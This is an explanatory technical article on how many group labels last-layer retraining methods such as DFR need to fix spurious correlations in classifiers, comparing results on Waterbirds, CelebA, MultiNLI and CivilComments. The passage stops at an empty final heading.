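# How many group labels last-layer debiasing needs, and how well a reference classifier can replace them

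## What are group labels, and why would a classifier need them?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from examples whose class is known, and it can learn to use features that merely accompany the right answer in those examples. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their scans. Such a feature, which predicts the class in the training data but does not define it, is called a spurious attribute. A core feature predicts the class everywhere, regardless of the spurious attribute's value.

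A group is the set of all examples that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute, and a group label (or group annotation) is a human-supplied record of the group to which an example belongs. Group labels let a developer find the groups on which a classifier fails and train it to do better on them. However, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) points out that developers often do not know the groups in advance, and that cost, privacy or fairness concerns can make annotating them difficult. Researchers therefore want to know how few group labels suffice, and whether guesses drawn from another model's predictions can replace them.

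### Blond hair in CelebA

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs annotated with many facial traits. Researchers usually use it to train a classifier to decide whether the person has blond hair. The core feature is the hair's appearance, and the spurious attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. The 162,770 training images fall into four groups: 71,629 women and 66,874 men without blond hair, 22,880 blond women, and only 1,387 blond men. About 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men.

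Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its class and $\ell$ a measure of how badly the model predicts that class. Blond men supply 0.85% of the terms in this sum. A model that misclassified all of them and nothing else would still be right on more than 99% of the training images.

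Small numbers are only part of the explanation, because using gender also lowers a model's average error. Suppose, as a simplification, that blond hair looks the same on men and women in photographs. In the training data, non-blond women outnumber blond women about 3 to 1, while non-blond men outnumber blond men about 48 to 1. A model with well-calibrated probabilities should then call a woman blond when the evidence from her hair favours blond by more than 3 to 1, but call a man blond only when it favours blond by more than 48 to 1. This is statistically sound for typical data, but it produces a wrong answer for a blond man photographed in poor light, an error that group labels expose.

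Researchers usually measure such errors by worst-group accuracy, a model's lowest accuracy on any group.

- The worst group need not be the smallest one. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, keep the notions apart: minority groups are small in the training data, whereas the worst group is whichever has the lowest test accuracy.
- It is a noisy number. The CelebA test set holds just 180 blond men, so for a model that classifies 85% of them correctly the standard error from sampling alone is about 2.7 percentage points. Differences of a point or two on CelebA deserve little trust without repeated runs, and repeated runs on the same 180 faces do not remove this part of the error.
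- The average accuracy printed next to it may be a weighted one. On Waterbirds, a bird-photograph benchmark whose test set has a different mix of groups from its training set, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training data.

### The four usual benchmarks

Most experiments on the subject use CelebA and three other datasets. The training counts below are those of LaBonte and colleagues.

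| Benchmark | Class | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Blond or not blond | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 0.9% |
| CivilComments (four-group version) | Toxic or not toxic | Mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity mention | 4.7% |
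| MultiNLI | Contradiction, entailment or neutral | Negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation | 0.7% |

Waterbirds is artificial. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, an ocean or lake for water and a forest for land. In the training set they put 95% of the birds of each class on the matching background and 5% on the other. (The counts circulate with the bird names swapped. Both Kirichenko and colleagues and Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, list the largest group, of 3,498 images, as waterbirds on water; it consists of landbirds on land.)

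The Waterbirds validation set has a different make-up from the training set, which complicates many comparisons. It is balanced by background within each class, with 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it because a validation set with the training proportions would have had too few examples of the rare groups (about 14 waterbirds on land) to estimate accuracy on them. They could do this only because they were generating the images themselves, and they warned that a real validation set would probably be as skewed as the training data. Anyone who trains on the Waterbirds validation set therefore gets data in which the background no longer predicts the bird, without having to balance it themselves, though landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by 3.5 to 1. Hill and colleagues avoid this advantage by holding out 20% of the training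 set instead. They also note that Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels, which they leave uncorrected, as LaBonte and colleagues did.

In MultiNLI, each example is a pair of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often used negation to produce contradictions, so 76% of the training pairs with "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without. The official test set is scored through an online leaderboard that doesn't report accuracy for each group, so Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and split it again into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing.

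CivilComments consists of comments on online news articles and has two versions. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes in data distribution, records separately whether a comment mentions each of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Combining each identity with each of the two classes gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. The other version merges the eight identities into a single yes-or-no attribute and has four groups. Kirichenko and colleagues report results for the worst of the 16 groups and LaBonte and colleagues for the worst of the four, so their numbers are not comparable. CivilComments also shows that the worst group need not be the smallest. LaBonte and colleagues found that ERM did worst on toxic comments that mention an identity, a group of 17,784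 comments.

### Where the labels go

A claim that some method "needs no group labels" can mean several things, because a project can spend labels in four places. On CelebA they look like this:

- Class labels say whether each person is blond. ERM needs them for all 162,770 training images and needs nothing else.
- Group labels on the training set add the gender of the person in each of those images.
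- Group labels on a held-out set cover data that played no part in training the network's features. Last-layer retraining, which keeps those features and fits only the final linear layer again, draws its examples from such a set.
- Group labels for model selection let the developer choose hyperparameters and a stopping point by worst-group accuracy, which nobody can compute without knowing the groups.

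In the benchmarks, the held-out examples and the model-selection examples often come from the same validation set. LaBonte and colleagues use half of it for each purpose, which on CelebA is just under 10,000 images per half.

Model selection often uses group labels too, though abstracts tend not to mention it. Idrissi and colleagues stressed in 2021 that, for every method they compared, including those that train on class labels alone, the final model was chosen using a validation set with attribute labels. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this was true of nearly all the literature. In papers from those years, "without group labels" usually means that group labels were not used in training.

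The number of labels used can also understate the work, because annotators have to search for examples of rare groups. Once the class is known, a group label takes one further judgement, about the attribute. But an annotator going through CelebA's training images at random will look at about 117 faces for each blond man found. If class labels already exist and the annotator looks only at the blond images, the number drops to between 17 and 18. A reweighting set (the examples, with any weights, on which the last layer is retrained) of a few hundred images may therefore take several thousand judgements to build.

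Most of this labeling work is unnecessary on the benchmarks themselves. Waterbirds images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so each background is already known, and on MultiNLI a search for four words yields every group label at no cost. The cost of group labels is easiest to see on CivilComments. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that at least ten annotators judged the toxicity of each of about 1.8 million comments, while questions about identity ("What genders are referenced in the comment?") covered a subset of 450,000, about a quarter of the total. On all four benchmarks, experiments that use fewer group labels do so by withholding labels the researchers already have.

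### Why balanced classes leave groups unbalanced

The cheapest correction uses class labels only. Class balancing gives every class equal weight, and Hill and colleagues distinguish three ways to do it: discard examples from the larger classes, sample the smaller classes more often, or multiply the loss on their examples. (The last two are equivalent in expectation.) Group balancing does the same with groups, and therefore needs group labels. On CelebA the two procedures give very different training distributions:

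| Group | Original share | After class balancing | After group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 44.0% | 25.9% | 25% |
| Men, not blond | 41.1% | 24.1% | 25% |
| Women, blond | 14.1% | 47.1% | 25% |
| Men, blond | 0.9% | 2.9% | 25% |

Class balancing multiplies the weight of every blond person, relative to everyone else, by about 5.7. The share of blond men more than triples, but so does the share of blond women, and there are still 16 or 17 blond women for each blond man. The evidence needed to call someone blond falls from 48 to 1 to about 8 to 1 for a man, and from 3 to 1 to roughly 1 to 2 for a woman. The ratio between the two thresholds stays at 15.4, and no reweighting by class can change it, because such reweighting scales both thresholds by the same factor.

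Class balancing can even make the gender shortcut more useful. On the original data, the crude rule that women are blond and men are not is right 55% of the time, while calling everybody non-blond is right 85% of the time. On class-balanced data, the crude rule rises to 71% and calling everybody non-blond drops to 50%. Real networks can also use the hair itself, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't predict what a network will learn. Group balancing removes the shortcut's advantage because half of the women and half of the men are then blond, so gender carries no information about the class.

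Class balancing changes almost nothing in MultiNLI because its three classes are already almost exactly equal in size. Entailments with a negation stay at 0.7% of the data.

The method of balancing groups also matters. Cutting every CelebA group down to the size of the smallest, the 1,387 photographs of blond men, leaves 5,548 images, or 3.4% of the training set. Reweighting keeps all the images, but each photograph of a blond man then counts about 29 times as much as it would in an ordinary average, and so does anything peculiar to those photographs.

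### Group DRO, the fully labelled standard

If every training example has a group label, a developer can drop the average and train directly for the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues proposed the version that later work treats as the reference point, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). It minimises the largest of the groups' average losses:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

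where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The model never receives the group label as an input, so nobody has to supply one at test time.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes an example, raises the weight of that example's group by an amount that grows with the loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. A group with high loss therefore comes to dominate training until its loss falls. Group balancing instead fixes the weights in advance from the group sizes, so it gives more weight to small groups even though they may not have a high loss.

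Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex in the parameters, and some technical conditions hold, there is a fixed weighting of the groups under which the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted loss. They also construct a non-convex example, with only two data points, in which no weighting works. The loss of a whole neural network is non-convex, but the logistic loss of a final linear layer fitted on fixed features is convex. A good set of weights therefore exists for that layer in principle, although finding it amounts to solving the group DRO problem first.

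If a large network memorises its training set, its loss is nearly zero on every group, including blond men. The maximum loss over groups then provides almost no training signal, even if the network still fails on new photographs of blond men. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine group DRO with strong regularisation or early stopping. In one variant, they also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. This puts more weight on small groups, where memorising does the most damage. Tuning these settings requires worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so on CelebA the full method needs 162,770 gender labels for training and another 19,867 for validation.

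## Why can retraining only the last layer help, and which labels does it use?

Group DRO adjusts every weight in a network and needs a group label for every training example. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a method they called deep feature reweighting (DFR) performs about as well on the usual benchmarks. DFR trains the network in the ordinary way, then replaces only the last layer, training the new one on a much smaller held-out set with group labels. It relies on the network already computing the core feature but giving it too little weight.

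### A two-feature example

ResNet-50, the image network in most of these experiments, turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers, its features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Imagine a Waterbirds network with only two features: a core feature $c$ that measures how much the bird looks like a waterbird, and a spurious feature $s$ that is $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. The last layer computes

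$$\text{score} = a\,c + b\,s$$

and the network predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive.

Birds are sometimes hard to make out, so suppose $c$ is normally distributed with mean $+1$ for waterbirds, mean $-1$ for landbirds, and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the classes are equally common and that 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. With plenty of data, ERM with the logistic loss makes the score equal to the log-odds of "waterbird". The bird contributes $2c$, and the background contributes $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ towards the class it usually accompanies, so $a = 2$ and $b = 2.94$. A typical waterbird on land has $c = 1$ and $s = -1$, so its score is $2 - 2.94 = -0.94$, and the network classifies it as a landbird.

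Now leave $c$ and $s$ alone and fit $a$ and $b$ again on data in which half of each class appears on each background. The background then contributes $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, so $b$ drops to 0 while $a$ stays at 2. The same bird scores $+2$, and the network gets it right. (Class balancing would change nothing here, since the classes are already equal.)

| Group | Typical score, ERM | Accuracy, ERM | Typical score, retrained | Accuracy, retrained |
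|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +4.94 | 99.3% | +2 | 84.1% |
| Waterbird on land | −0.94 | 31.9% | +2 | 84.1% |
| Landbird on water | +0.94 | 31.9% | −2 | 84.1% |
| Landbird on land | −4.94 | 99.3% | −2 | 84.1% |

Retraining lowers average accuracy from 96.0% to 84.1% on data with the original mix, because the background was informative there. The noise in the core feature $c$ limits worst-group accuracy to 84.1% for any choice of $a$ and $b$. If that noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, retraining would give 97.7% in every group.

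A real network has no single feature for the bird, but Kirichenko and colleagues found something close to this sum on Waterbirds. They gave a trained network each bird on a plain grey background, then each background without its bird, and the two scores added up to nearly the network's score for the full picture. The network apparently processes bird and background almost separately and combines them in the last layer. Waterbirds is a favourable case because its images are made by pasting two pictures together. Gender and hair may not be as easy to separate in a photograph of a face.

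### DFR step by step

1. Train the network by ERM on the whole training set. This takes class labels only.
2. Discard the last layer. Run the held-out examples through the rest of the network once and save their features, rescaled to have mean zero and unit variance.
3. Build a reweighting set. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set yields 133 images per group, or 532 in all.
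4. Fit a logistic regression on the saved features.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random subsets and average the ten sets of weights. The average becomes the new last layer.

For two classes, coded as $y_i = \pm 1$, the regression in step 4 looks for the weights $w$ and intercept $w_0$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w^\top z_i + w_0)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1,$$

where $z_i$ holds the features of example $i$ and $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty, called $\ell_1$ regularisation, sets many weights to exactly zero. It matters because 532 images are few for choosing 2,048 weights. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging helped too: on CelebA a single fit reached about 85%, and the average of three reached 88.6%.

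The penalty's strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues split the validation set in half, fitted the last layer on one half with each of seven strengths, and kept the one that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refitted the layer on the full validation set. They therefore used the same group labels both to retrain the layer and to choose $\lambda$.

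Their 2022 results on the four benchmarks, with CivilComments scored on the worst of its 16 overlapping groups, were as follows.

| Benchmark | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
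| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO on three benchmarks and trails it by three points on MultiNLI. The comparison is slightly uneven because DFR fits weights to validation examples that group DRO uses only for tuning, and on Waterbirds those examples have balanced backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite a later comparison, *Change is Hard* (Yang and colleagues, 2023), in which DFR had the best average performance of many methods on spurious-correlation benchmarks when the spurious attributes were unknown.

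The balanced validation data explains much of DFR's gain over ERM, but the features ERM learns from the biased training set also contribute. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by taking a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and training all its layers on the balanced validation set alone. It reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about four points below DFR on each.

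### Do ERM features contain the core feature?

The most direct evidence comes from a test by Kirichenko and colleagues, who trained ResNet-50 by ERM on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against grey. The network trained on the usual version, in which 95% of birds have the matching background, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary images and 93.7% on grey ones. When every training bird had the matching background, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. These biased networks could therefore recognise the birds nearly as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds, which reached 95.5%.

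However, these networks had already learned about birds from ImageNet. To rule out this pretraining as the explanation, the same team trained small networks from scratch on artificial data. In ColorMNIST, the classes are pairs of handwritten digits, and each class usually has its own colour. With 95% of the digits in the usual colour, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 40.8% and DFR raised it to 91.6%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on data without the colour correlation. With 99.5% in the usual colour, ERM scored 0% and DFR 80.4%. A network's features can therefore contain most of the information needed to classify its worst group correctly, even when the network gets every example in that group wrong.

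The evidence that networks learn the core feature is weaker when the spurious correlation is perfect. In the Dominoes datasets, the top half of each image shows a 0 or a 1, which is the spurious attribute, and the bottom half shows a harder image of another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on these images, fitted a last layer to recover the bottom half, and compared the results with a control network trained only on top halves. At correlations of 95% and 99%, the networks trained on whole images beat the control on all three datasets. At 100%, they beat it only for digits (99% against 92%) and did no better for clothing and vehicles. For those two datasets, whatever the last layer recovered could have come from generic shape features that any digit classifier learns. A few training images that break the correlation seem to matter a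 good deal when the core feature is hard to learn.

### Architecture and pretraining

If retraining can only use what the features contain, the choice of network may matter as much as the choice of debiasing method. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained networks in different ways, then evaluated their features by applying DFR to each network and comparing the worst-group accuracies.

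They first compared training methods. On Waterbirds, ERM reached 68.8% and group DRO reached 90.6%. After DFR, ERM's features gave 91.1% and group DRO's gave 90.0%. Across six datasets, no group-robust method improved on ERM's features by more than one or two points. DFR did not improve the best group DRO models, except on a satellite dataset whose test images come from later years than the training images. Group DRO therefore seems to succeed mainly by finding a good last layer, and it needs group labels for the entire training set to do so.

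Architecture and pretraining made a larger difference. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA and found that worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly in line with average accuracy. The best model was ConvNext Large, a convolutional network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with many more classes. With DFR, it reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, about four points higher than ResNet-50 with DFR on each dataset, without additional group labels. Transformers showed no advantage over convolutional networks of similar accuracy.

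A better network still needs the retraining. On CelebA, no model exceeded 51% accuracy on the worst group before DFR, and the ResNet-101 that reached 51% had lower average accuracy than the largest ConvNext.

On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining works largely because of pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds images and fitted a last layer on the balanced validation data. It reached 88.2%, against 92.9% after ordinary training on Waterbirds. A ConvNext Large with the larger pretraining set scored 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. That pretraining set includes many of the same bird species as classes, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning. Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier trained ResNet-50 from random weights. DFR reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds,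 whose 4,795 images are too few to learn good features from scratch, but 85.0% on CelebA. CelebA is therefore better evidence that ERM learns core features from biased data without pretraining.

Regularisation mostly affected the last layer. On CelebA, turning off weight decay (a penalty on large weights throughout the network) gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR, about five points below the best setting, and the highest after it. Worst-group accuracy before DFR is therefore a poor basis for choosing a network whose last layer will be retrained. On a chest X-ray dataset in which most positive images show a chest drain, Izmailov and colleagues found that DFR rarely improved on the original last layer.

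### Why the last layer needs new examples

Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, developed a method closely related to DFR at about the same time. They split the training set at random. In the version they recommend, they train the network by ERM on 70% of the data, without group labels, and then train a new last layer on the remaining 30%, with group labels. They fit that layer by group DRO, whereas DFR uses logistic regression on balanced subsets.

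The last layer is retrained on a separate split because a network behaves differently on examples it has memorised than on new ones. On Waterbirds, the network correctly classified all 38 waterbirds on land that it had trained on, but only 8 of the 18 in the other split. Memorised examples have almost no loss left for the last layer to learn from, and their features may not resemble those of new examples from the same group. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the last layer on the same examples used to train the features, worst-group accuracy was 75.2% on Waterbirds and 69.2% on CelebA, compared with 89.6% and 90.6% when they used separate splits.

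Kirichenko and colleagues saw a smaller drop from reusing training data, from 92.9% to 90.2% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA. To isolate the cause more cleanly, they also left the minority groups out of the ERM stage and used them only to retrain the last layer. This raised CelebA from 80.7% to 89.0%, CivilComments from 58.0% to 66.5%, and MultiNLI by 1.5 points, while Waterbirds did not change. On CelebA and CivilComments, then, minority examples helped more in retraining the last layer than in training the features.

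The two methods spend group labels differently:

| Method | Data for the features | Group labels for the last layer | Group labels for model selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | All training data | Validation set | Same validation set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Independent splits, 30% | 70% of training data | Other 30% of training data | Whole validation set | 89.6% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 68.6% |
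| Independent splits, validation labels only | All training data | Half the validation set | Other half | 90.9% | 88.5% | 77.4% | 70.3% |

The 30% in the second row doesn't include the labels used for model selection. On CelebA, the total is 48,831 labelled training images plus all 19,867 validation images, about three and a half times as many as DFR uses. The extra labels helped little. Nguyen and colleagues did about as well with validation labels alone as with the 30% split on three of the benchmarks, and the two-point difference on CelebA is within the sampling error of a test set with 180 blond men. Their comparison with group DRO also somewhat favours their own method, because they report 86.0% for group DRO on Waterbirds, while a version with the group-size adjustment reaches 90.5%.

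Both teams found that retraining more of the network is not better. Nguyen and colleagues applied group DRO to the same 30% split and got 90.4% on CelebA by training the last layer and 78.3% by training all layers. The teams disagree on how to balance the data. In Kirichenko and colleagues' DFR experiments, subsampling did much better than drawing from the groups at equal rates without discarding anything (88.3% against 67.7% on CelebA's validation set). Nguyen and colleagues found that subsampling did worse than reweighting on Waterbirds (81.1% against 87.1%) and that group DRO beat both on every benchmark. Neither comparison isolates the effect of balancing. The equal-rate runs also used a different optimiser from DFR and lacked its $\ell_1$ penalty, so part of the 20-point difference may come from those changes.

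### How small can the reweighting set be?

Kirichenko and colleagues varied the size of the reweighting set only in a separate experiment on photographs with shuffled backgrounds, not on the four benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues ran a better test, in which they kept random fractions of the validation set's group labels and trained the last layer on those alone. The image counts below are calculated from those fractions.

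| Share of validation labels | Waterbirds images | Worst group | CelebA images | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 240 | 90.4% | about 3,970 | 89.6% |
| 10% | about 120 | 88.2% | about 1,990 | 87.6% |
| 5% | about 60 | 87.8% | about 990 | 87.3% |

In the same paper, ERM scored 69.8% on Waterbirds and 44.4% on CelebA, so about 60 labelled images recovered most of the gain on Waterbirds, and about 1,000 did on CelebA. The smallest Waterbirds set had seven images in its rarest group. Nguyen and colleagues had to tune the regularisation, learning rate and batch size for these small sets. They chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on the same examples that trained the layer, which avoids the need for another labelled set but would be risky with a more flexible model.

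The number of rare examples appears to matter far more than the total. In another experiment on the 30% split, Nguyen and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest. This reduced Waterbirds from 1,439 images to 72, and worst-group accuracy fell from 88.9% to 87.6%. It reduced CelebA from 48,831 images to 1,692, and worst-group accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.7%.

Their theoretical analysis points the same way. For a linear classifier on fixed features, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the largest gap between a group's true loss and its loss on the retraining examples is at most

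$$\max_g \left[ \frac{2B}{n_g}\lVert X_g \rVert_F + 3(\ln 2 + B)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2G/\delta)}{2n_g}} \right],$$

where $n_g$ is the number of retraining examples in group $g$, $X_g$ is the matrix of their features and $\lVert X_g \rVert_F$ its overall size, $B$ limits the size of the weights, and $G$ is the number of groups. If the feature vectors have bounded length, both terms shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, so the rarest group usually determines the bound and more examples of common groups do not help. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such bounds are probably too loose to predict actual accuracies. The argument also needs features that do not depend on the retraining examples, which is a further reason for the split.

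Random labelling is therefore an inefficient way to build a small reweighting set from skewed data. Nguyen and colleagues labelled a random 10% of the Waterbirds training set, which would contain five or six waterbirds on land, and got a worst-group accuracy of 83.5% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. At 5%, they dropped Waterbirds because they could not draw any waterbirds on land, and on CivilComments the standard deviation across three runs rose to 7.8 points. They suggest filtering by class before annotating.

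## How much of the gain remains without any group labels?

DFR needs group labels to balance the reweighting set. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues tested class-balanced last-layer retraining, a version that balances only the classes and so needs only class labels. The developer draws each held-out example for the new last layer by picking a class at random, with equal chances, and then a random example from that class.

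For comparison, they ran their own version of DFR, which follows the same procedure but picks a group at random instead of a class. It differs slightly from Kirichenko and colleagues' original in that it fits the layer by gradient descent on small batches, penalises squared weights by a fixed amount, and doesn't average over ten subsets. The held-out set was half of each validation set, which came to 600 images for Waterbirds, 9,934 images for CelebA, 22,590 comments for CivilComments and 41,231 sentence pairs for MultiNLI. Class-balanced retraining used no group labels for model selection either, because its settings were fixed, mostly at values from earlier papers.

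| Benchmark | Worst group, ERM | Retrained, no balancing | Retrained, classes balanced | Retrained, groups balanced (DFR) | Share of DFR's gain from class balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.4% | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% | 101% |
| CelebA | 44.1% | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% | 69% |
| CivilComments | 63.8% | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% | 92% |
| MultiNLI | 67.4% | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% | None |

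LaBonte and colleagues summarise these results by reporting that class-balanced retraining reached 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy on average, compared with 76% without class balancing. This summary is generous, because ERM also reaches 76% without any retraining. The last column of the table instead compares the two methods' improvements over ERM. Class-balanced retraining achieved all of DFR's improvement on Waterbirds and none of it on MultiNLI, where it scored below ERM. All the accuracies are means of three runs. The CivilComments percentage is the least certain, because ERM's score there had a standard deviation of 6.2 points.

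Class balancing lowered average accuracy on CivilComments from 92.0% to 87.1%, about as much as DFR did. On CelebA, it lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The retrained layers in the table used features from networks that were also trained with class balancing. With features from networks trained without it, class-balanced retraining of the last layer still reached 71.1% on CelebA and 78.4% on CivilComments, within about one standard deviation of the figures above. A developer can therefore apply the method to an existing network by retraining only its last layer.

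### When balancing the classes also balances the groups

The results differ between benchmarks mostly because class balancing also balances the groups more in some benchmarks than in others. The shares below, calculated from the validation counts, are for one group that ERM does badly on in each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Group | Share of held-out set | After class balancing | After group balancing |
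|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 11.1% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25.0% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention an identity | 6.5% | 29.1% | 25.0% |
| MultiNLI | Entailments with a negation | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.7% |

The Waterbirds validation set already has balanced backgrounds, so balancing the classes balances the groups exactly. The score of 92.6% is therefore weak evidence of how well debiasing works without group labels.

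CivilComments is better evidence. Toxic comments are rare, but 58% of them mention an identity, so giving the classes equal weight leaves each group with 19% to 31% of the total. On CelebA and MultiNLI, the rarest group stays rare even after the classes are balanced.

If the last layer gives correct probabilities, class balancing raises its intercept by the logarithm of the ratio of the class sizes (about 1.7 on CelebA) and leaves its weights unchanged. The network becomes more likely to classify anyone as blond, but it relies on gender as much as before. Real networks don't give exactly correct probabilities, so in practice the weights will also change somewhat.

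### How much worst-group data does the last layer need?

LaBonte and colleagues also measured how accuracy changes as the reweighting set becomes less balanced. They started from a small set with equal groups, which on CelebA had 92 photographs from each. They then replaced some of the blond men, the worst group, with blond women, which kept the total at 368 and the classes equal in size. They give the amount of worst-group data as a percentage of the number needed for balance, so at 25% the set had 23 blond men (6% of the set), 161 blond women, and 92 people in each non-blond group. Where ERM did similarly badly on two groups, as on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, they reduced both.

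| Worst-group data | Blond men in the CelebA set | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no retraining | – | 72.4% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 67.4% | 0% |
| 2.5% | about 2 | 53.5% | 61.1% | 75.3% | 67.3% | 4% |
| 12.5% | about 12 | 63.1% | 72.0% | 75.5% | 67.6% | 32% |
| 25% | 23 | 73.6% | 78.2% | 75.5% | 67.8% | 56% |
| 37.5% | about 35 | 80.2% | 81.5% | 75.6% | 67.8% | 67% |
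| 50% | 46 | 83.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 67.9% | 76% |
| 100% | 92 | 90.4% | 88.7% | 76.1% | 68.3% | 100% |

According to the paper's text, the first 25% of worst-group data provides 67% of the gain over ERM, averaged over the four benchmarks. In the appendix figures, it provides only 56%, and reaching 67% takes 37.5% of that data. The third version of the paper still contains this mismatch. Both averages are poor summaries because MultiNLI makes up a quarter of each, yet its entire gain is 0.9 points, with standard deviations of about two points.

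On CelebA, a set with only about two blond men raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points, and nearly all of that gain must come from making the classes equal in size. Adding more blond men raised accuracy another 27 points, with diminishing returns.

On Waterbirds, retraining on a badly skewed set made the network worse. The balanced set had only about 33 images per group, and rounding left no landbirds on water or waterbirds on land at 2.5%. The background then predicted the bird perfectly, and accuracy fell to 53.5%. Even at 12.5%, where the backgrounds were slightly better mixed than in the training data, retraining scored nine points below ERM.

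Results on CivilComments hardly changed. At 2.5%, by the same arithmetic, the set had about 13 toxic comments that mention an identity and more than 1,000 that don't, while half of the non-toxic comments mentioned one. An identity mention was therefore a strong sign that a comment was not toxic. Yet the retrained layer correctly classified at least 75% of toxic comments with an identity mention, far more than ERM did. The original network's main fault on this benchmark seems to have been that it labeled too few comments toxic, which a change of intercept can fix. The standard deviation was about five points, so noise could hide a small effect of identity mentions.

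The CelebA figures also help separate the effect of the number of blond men from that of their proportion. CelebA's full held-out set contains about 91 blond men, as many as the balanced set of 368 images. But class-balanced retraining on the full set reached only 71.1% from the same kind of ERM network, compared with 88.7% for the balanced set. Men make up 6% of blond people in the full set, the same proportion as in the 12.5% row, where accuracy was 72.0% with only a dozen blond men. Adding more than 9,500 other photographs to the balanced set therefore lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, and choosing which photographs to discard requires gender labels. Nguyen and colleagues did find that the rarest group's size sets the limit, but for methods that already used group labels to balance the groups or to give more weight to those with high loss.

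### The "free lunch"

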